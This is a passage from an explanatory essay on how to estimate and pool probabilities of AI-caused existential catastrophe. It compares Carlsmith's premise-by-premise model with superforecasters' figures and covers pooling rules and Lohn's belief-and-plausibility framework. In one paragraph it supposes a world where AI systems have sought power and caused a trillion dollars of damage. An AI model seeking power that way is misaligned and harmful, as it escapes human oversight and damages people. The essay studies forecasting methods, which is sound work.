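which is lower than either side's own total. The opposite choice gives

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%,

which is higher than either. Each side gave the lower estimates on the premises where the first mixture relies on it. The mixture makes sense only if both sides were imagining similar AI systems, and superforecasters who thought dangerous systems fairly likely may have pictured milder ones than Carlsmith did. The comparison is also not a clean one between two groups, since Carlsmith is a single specialist in AI risk and the project's records class some of the superforecasters as AI experts.

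Another objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can push the total too low, which some critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' median direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises.

Part of that difference may come from using medians, which can produce a gap even when no forecaster has made a mistake. In a group of three, one forecaster might give two premises 10% and 80%, another 80% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two numbers gives 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%.

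Forecasters can also err by not assuming that the earlier premises are true. By the fifth premise, they should imagine a world where AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who gives 5% because a takeover seems unlikely today isn't estimating the probability for that world. If the right answer for that world were 20%, the product of the probabilities would be four times as high.

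Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, a sensible check. But a difference could also mean that the direct estimate was too high, so the 1% isn't necessarily more accurate than the 0.2%. The superforecasters' answers to other questions raise similar doubts. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for the first premise. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith questions whether that difference is enough to explain so large a gap.

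Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat in response to the superforecasters, since higher numbers from them would have raised it. He did not move far because he found their written arguments unpersuasive, was unsure how much their records counted on long-range questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also acknowledges that good forecasters may be better mainly at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, and that this skill might not show in their written arguments. If so, it would be a mistake to ignore their numbers just because their reasons seem weak.

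### Pooling the estimates

Readers can combine the two groups' estimates by a fixed rule instead of choosing a group, but they still have to choose the rule. Two common rules are the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). For the XPT medians of 3% and 0.38%, the odds are 0.0309 and 0.00381. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.1%.

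| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% (extinction, XPT) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 20% and 0.12% (existential catastrophe, 2023) | 10% | 1.7% |

The choice of rule for combining the forecasts can matter as much as the choice of group. For the 2023 groups, changing the rule changes the combined estimate by a factor of about six, while using the concerned group's 20% alone would only double the arithmetic mean.

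The arithmetic mean is correct for someone who thinks that one of the two estimates is right and that each is equally likely to be. A 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12% give an overall risk of about 10%.

The geometric mean suits someone who sees both numbers as imperfect readings of the same evidence. If both groups learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of their odds doubles too, so the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, the 2023 groups would arrive at 16.8% if they updated first and 18.3% if they pooled first.

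*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends logarithmic pooling when experts disagree about the same evidence. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this means taking the geometric mean of their odds. The paper uses other rules when each expert brings independent evidence. If the experts claim no ignorance, one of these rules multiplies their odds, which would turn 3% and 0.38% into about 0.01%. The result is far below both estimates because the rule counts each group's low number as a separate reason to think extinction unlikely. This rule would be a poor choice for the XPT groups, which had read much of the same material.

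A single tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean. One skeptic in the 2023 study began with a probability of one in a billion. If that estimate replaces 0.12% in a pool with 20%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.7% to 0.0016%.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that means are misleading when people's uncertainty about the separate steps spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if he is right, a government can't decide how much to spend on protection from that alone, because if most possible worlds are safe and a few are very dangerous, the dangerous ones can account for nearly all of the expected damage. In an online discussion of the essay, he defended the geometric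 mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for simple means.

No rule for combining forecasts can remove a bias that most forecasters share. Both means also always fall between the two groups' estimates, though the true risk could lie outside that range.

### Declining to give a single number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They cite the lack of precedents and of a good theory, and point out that a forecaster who exaggerates small risks can keep an excellent record.

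Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The second forecaster is wrong only about the rarest 1% of events, and scores only slightly worse on those, so chance can easily obscure the difference in their scores. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

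Much of this difficulty comes from how they set up the comparison. If both forecasters answered the same questions, they would give identical answers 99% of the time and most of the luck would cancel out. Under the logarithmic score, roughly 110,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,100 if every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%. That is still a very large contest, and the winner's skill might not carry over to AI.

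Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a democratic government to restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would burden companies and users who could fairly ask where the probability of extinction came from. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. If anyone must use the XPT's numbers, they prefer the superforecasters', though they say even those may be far too high.

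A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty about the size of the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them, so nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions are unnecessary. Their rule about legitimacy doesn't settle this either, because a government that permits a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably object.

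Karger replied more practically to Rodriguez and Harris that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts anyway. People at congressional hearings on AI already assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but rarely say how large. Published estimates let others see where they disagree. Karger compares this to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because economists soon learn what inflation was. But he is right that people who refuse to name a probability can still act on one.

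He suggests checking whether a decision would change if the risk were 3% instead of 0.3%. If it wouldn't, nobody needs to choose between the groups. Clancy's model shows how this works for engineered pathogens. Under the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of humanity's present well-being. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth more than 20,000 to 100,000 years. The choice of group matters only to people whose valuation falls between those two ranges, since someone who values the future at 50 years should favor faster science under either forecast, and someone who values it at a million years should oppose it.

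Lohn would keep probabilities but add his figures for belief and plausibility. He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on those faces. Your belief in a star, in his technical sense, is 1/6, because you know of one star among six faces. Its plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces could also have stars. If you saw every face, the three numbers would be the same. The gap between belief and plausibility therefore measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

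Lohn describes each expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C/(C + N), so experts can give the same probability while claiming very different amounts of knowledge. An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, claiming complete knowledge of the odds, while another might mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, claiming almost none.

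Experts and superforecasters could therefore agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree only about the evidence against it. Suppose both groups had a belief in extinction of 0.001. The experts would need an N of about 0.03 to arrive at a probability of 3%, which makes the plausibility of extinction 97%. The superforecasters would need an N of about 0.26 to arrive at 0.38%, which makes the plausibility 74%. Nobody asked the XPT's participants for these numbers, so they may have disagreed about both kinds of evidence.

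Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are no easier to judge than probability, and that people have had less practice with them. Combining experts' views is also harder. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

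Bounds also leave the decision open. Someone offered an even-money bet on a star knows that the belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6, but still has to accept or refuse. Accepting makes sense only if a star seems at least as likely as not. A government deciding whether to pay for protection against AI faces the same problem, because the protection is worth buying only above a certain probability, which depends on its cost and benefit.
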